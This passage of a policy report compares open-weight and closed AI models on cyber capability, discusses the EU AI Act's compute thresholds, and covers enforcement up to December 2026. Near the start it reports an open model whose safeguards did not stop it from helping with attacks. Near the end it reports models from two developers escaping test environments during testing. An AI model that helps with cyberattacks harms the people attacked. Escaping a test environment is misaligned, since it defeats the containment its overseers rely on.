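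In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. But Epoch AI's figure for the overall lag, which averaged three months until October 2025, had since grown, so it isn't clear that open models are catching up in general.

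Both estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to The Decoder, a later British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 was the best open model at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

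Even if open models lagged closed ones by a year, hospitals and power companies would have little time to replace insecure software. But this lag does not measure harm, and open weights have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. It can also keep using the same version, whereas the supplier of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Open models make governments and small companies less dependent on a few suppliers, most of them in another country.

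Openness also lets outsiders scrutinize models in ways they could not scrutinize GPT-3. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can look for weaknesses in the method. Researchers also need access to the training text, though, because they can't check it for gaps if developers release only the parameters.

The worry about inherited flaws applies to both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but an update can also introduce a new flaw for all of them. With open weights, anyone can find and fix a flaw, but the fix reaches other copies only if their owners choose to install it.

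### Compute thresholds in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that need extra attention. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) gives two thresholds. A model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it also poses systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across society. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches the lower threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

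Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, have outside experts test the models, and report serious incidents.

The figures in this table are for pre-training. Those for GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

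| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Percentage of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |

The last two rows illustrate the main objection, that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4 scores 126, but only GPT-4 is above the threshold. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in AISI's cyber tests, is also below it unless its later training used a lot of compute. The lower threshold has the same problem, since it would cover GPT-3 but not LLaMA-13B, which performs about as well with a quarter of the training compute. Compute also does not measure what a model learned. O'Brien and colleagues'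 filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of parameters and training tokens, so no compute threshold could distinguish them.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is only a presumption. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, the size of its dataset, and whether it handles images or sound as well as text. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, so it is a reasonable first filter for very large training runs. But it can't show that a smaller run is safe, and for those the law depends on officials noticing a capable model and designating it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues for evaluating and controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models, which would avoid this problem but require much more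 testing.

The European Commission also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original model, according to its *General FAQ*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. Most of the new duties cover only the modification, but anyone who passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

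For a model of fixed size, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens, so someone fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 5.2 trillion tokens to become its provider. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2 percent of the original compute, and O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 0.06 percent. The rule serves its purpose of sparing thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it has almost no connection with how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

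### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not these duties. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

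The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

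The companies' answers arrived on 24 November. In December, KultureGeek relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January 2027. A spokesman confirmed only that officials were studying the answers, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone. One legal difficulty is that the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, but its systemic-risk duties also cover risks from a model's development. Because the incidents happened during testing, the outcome may decide how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work.
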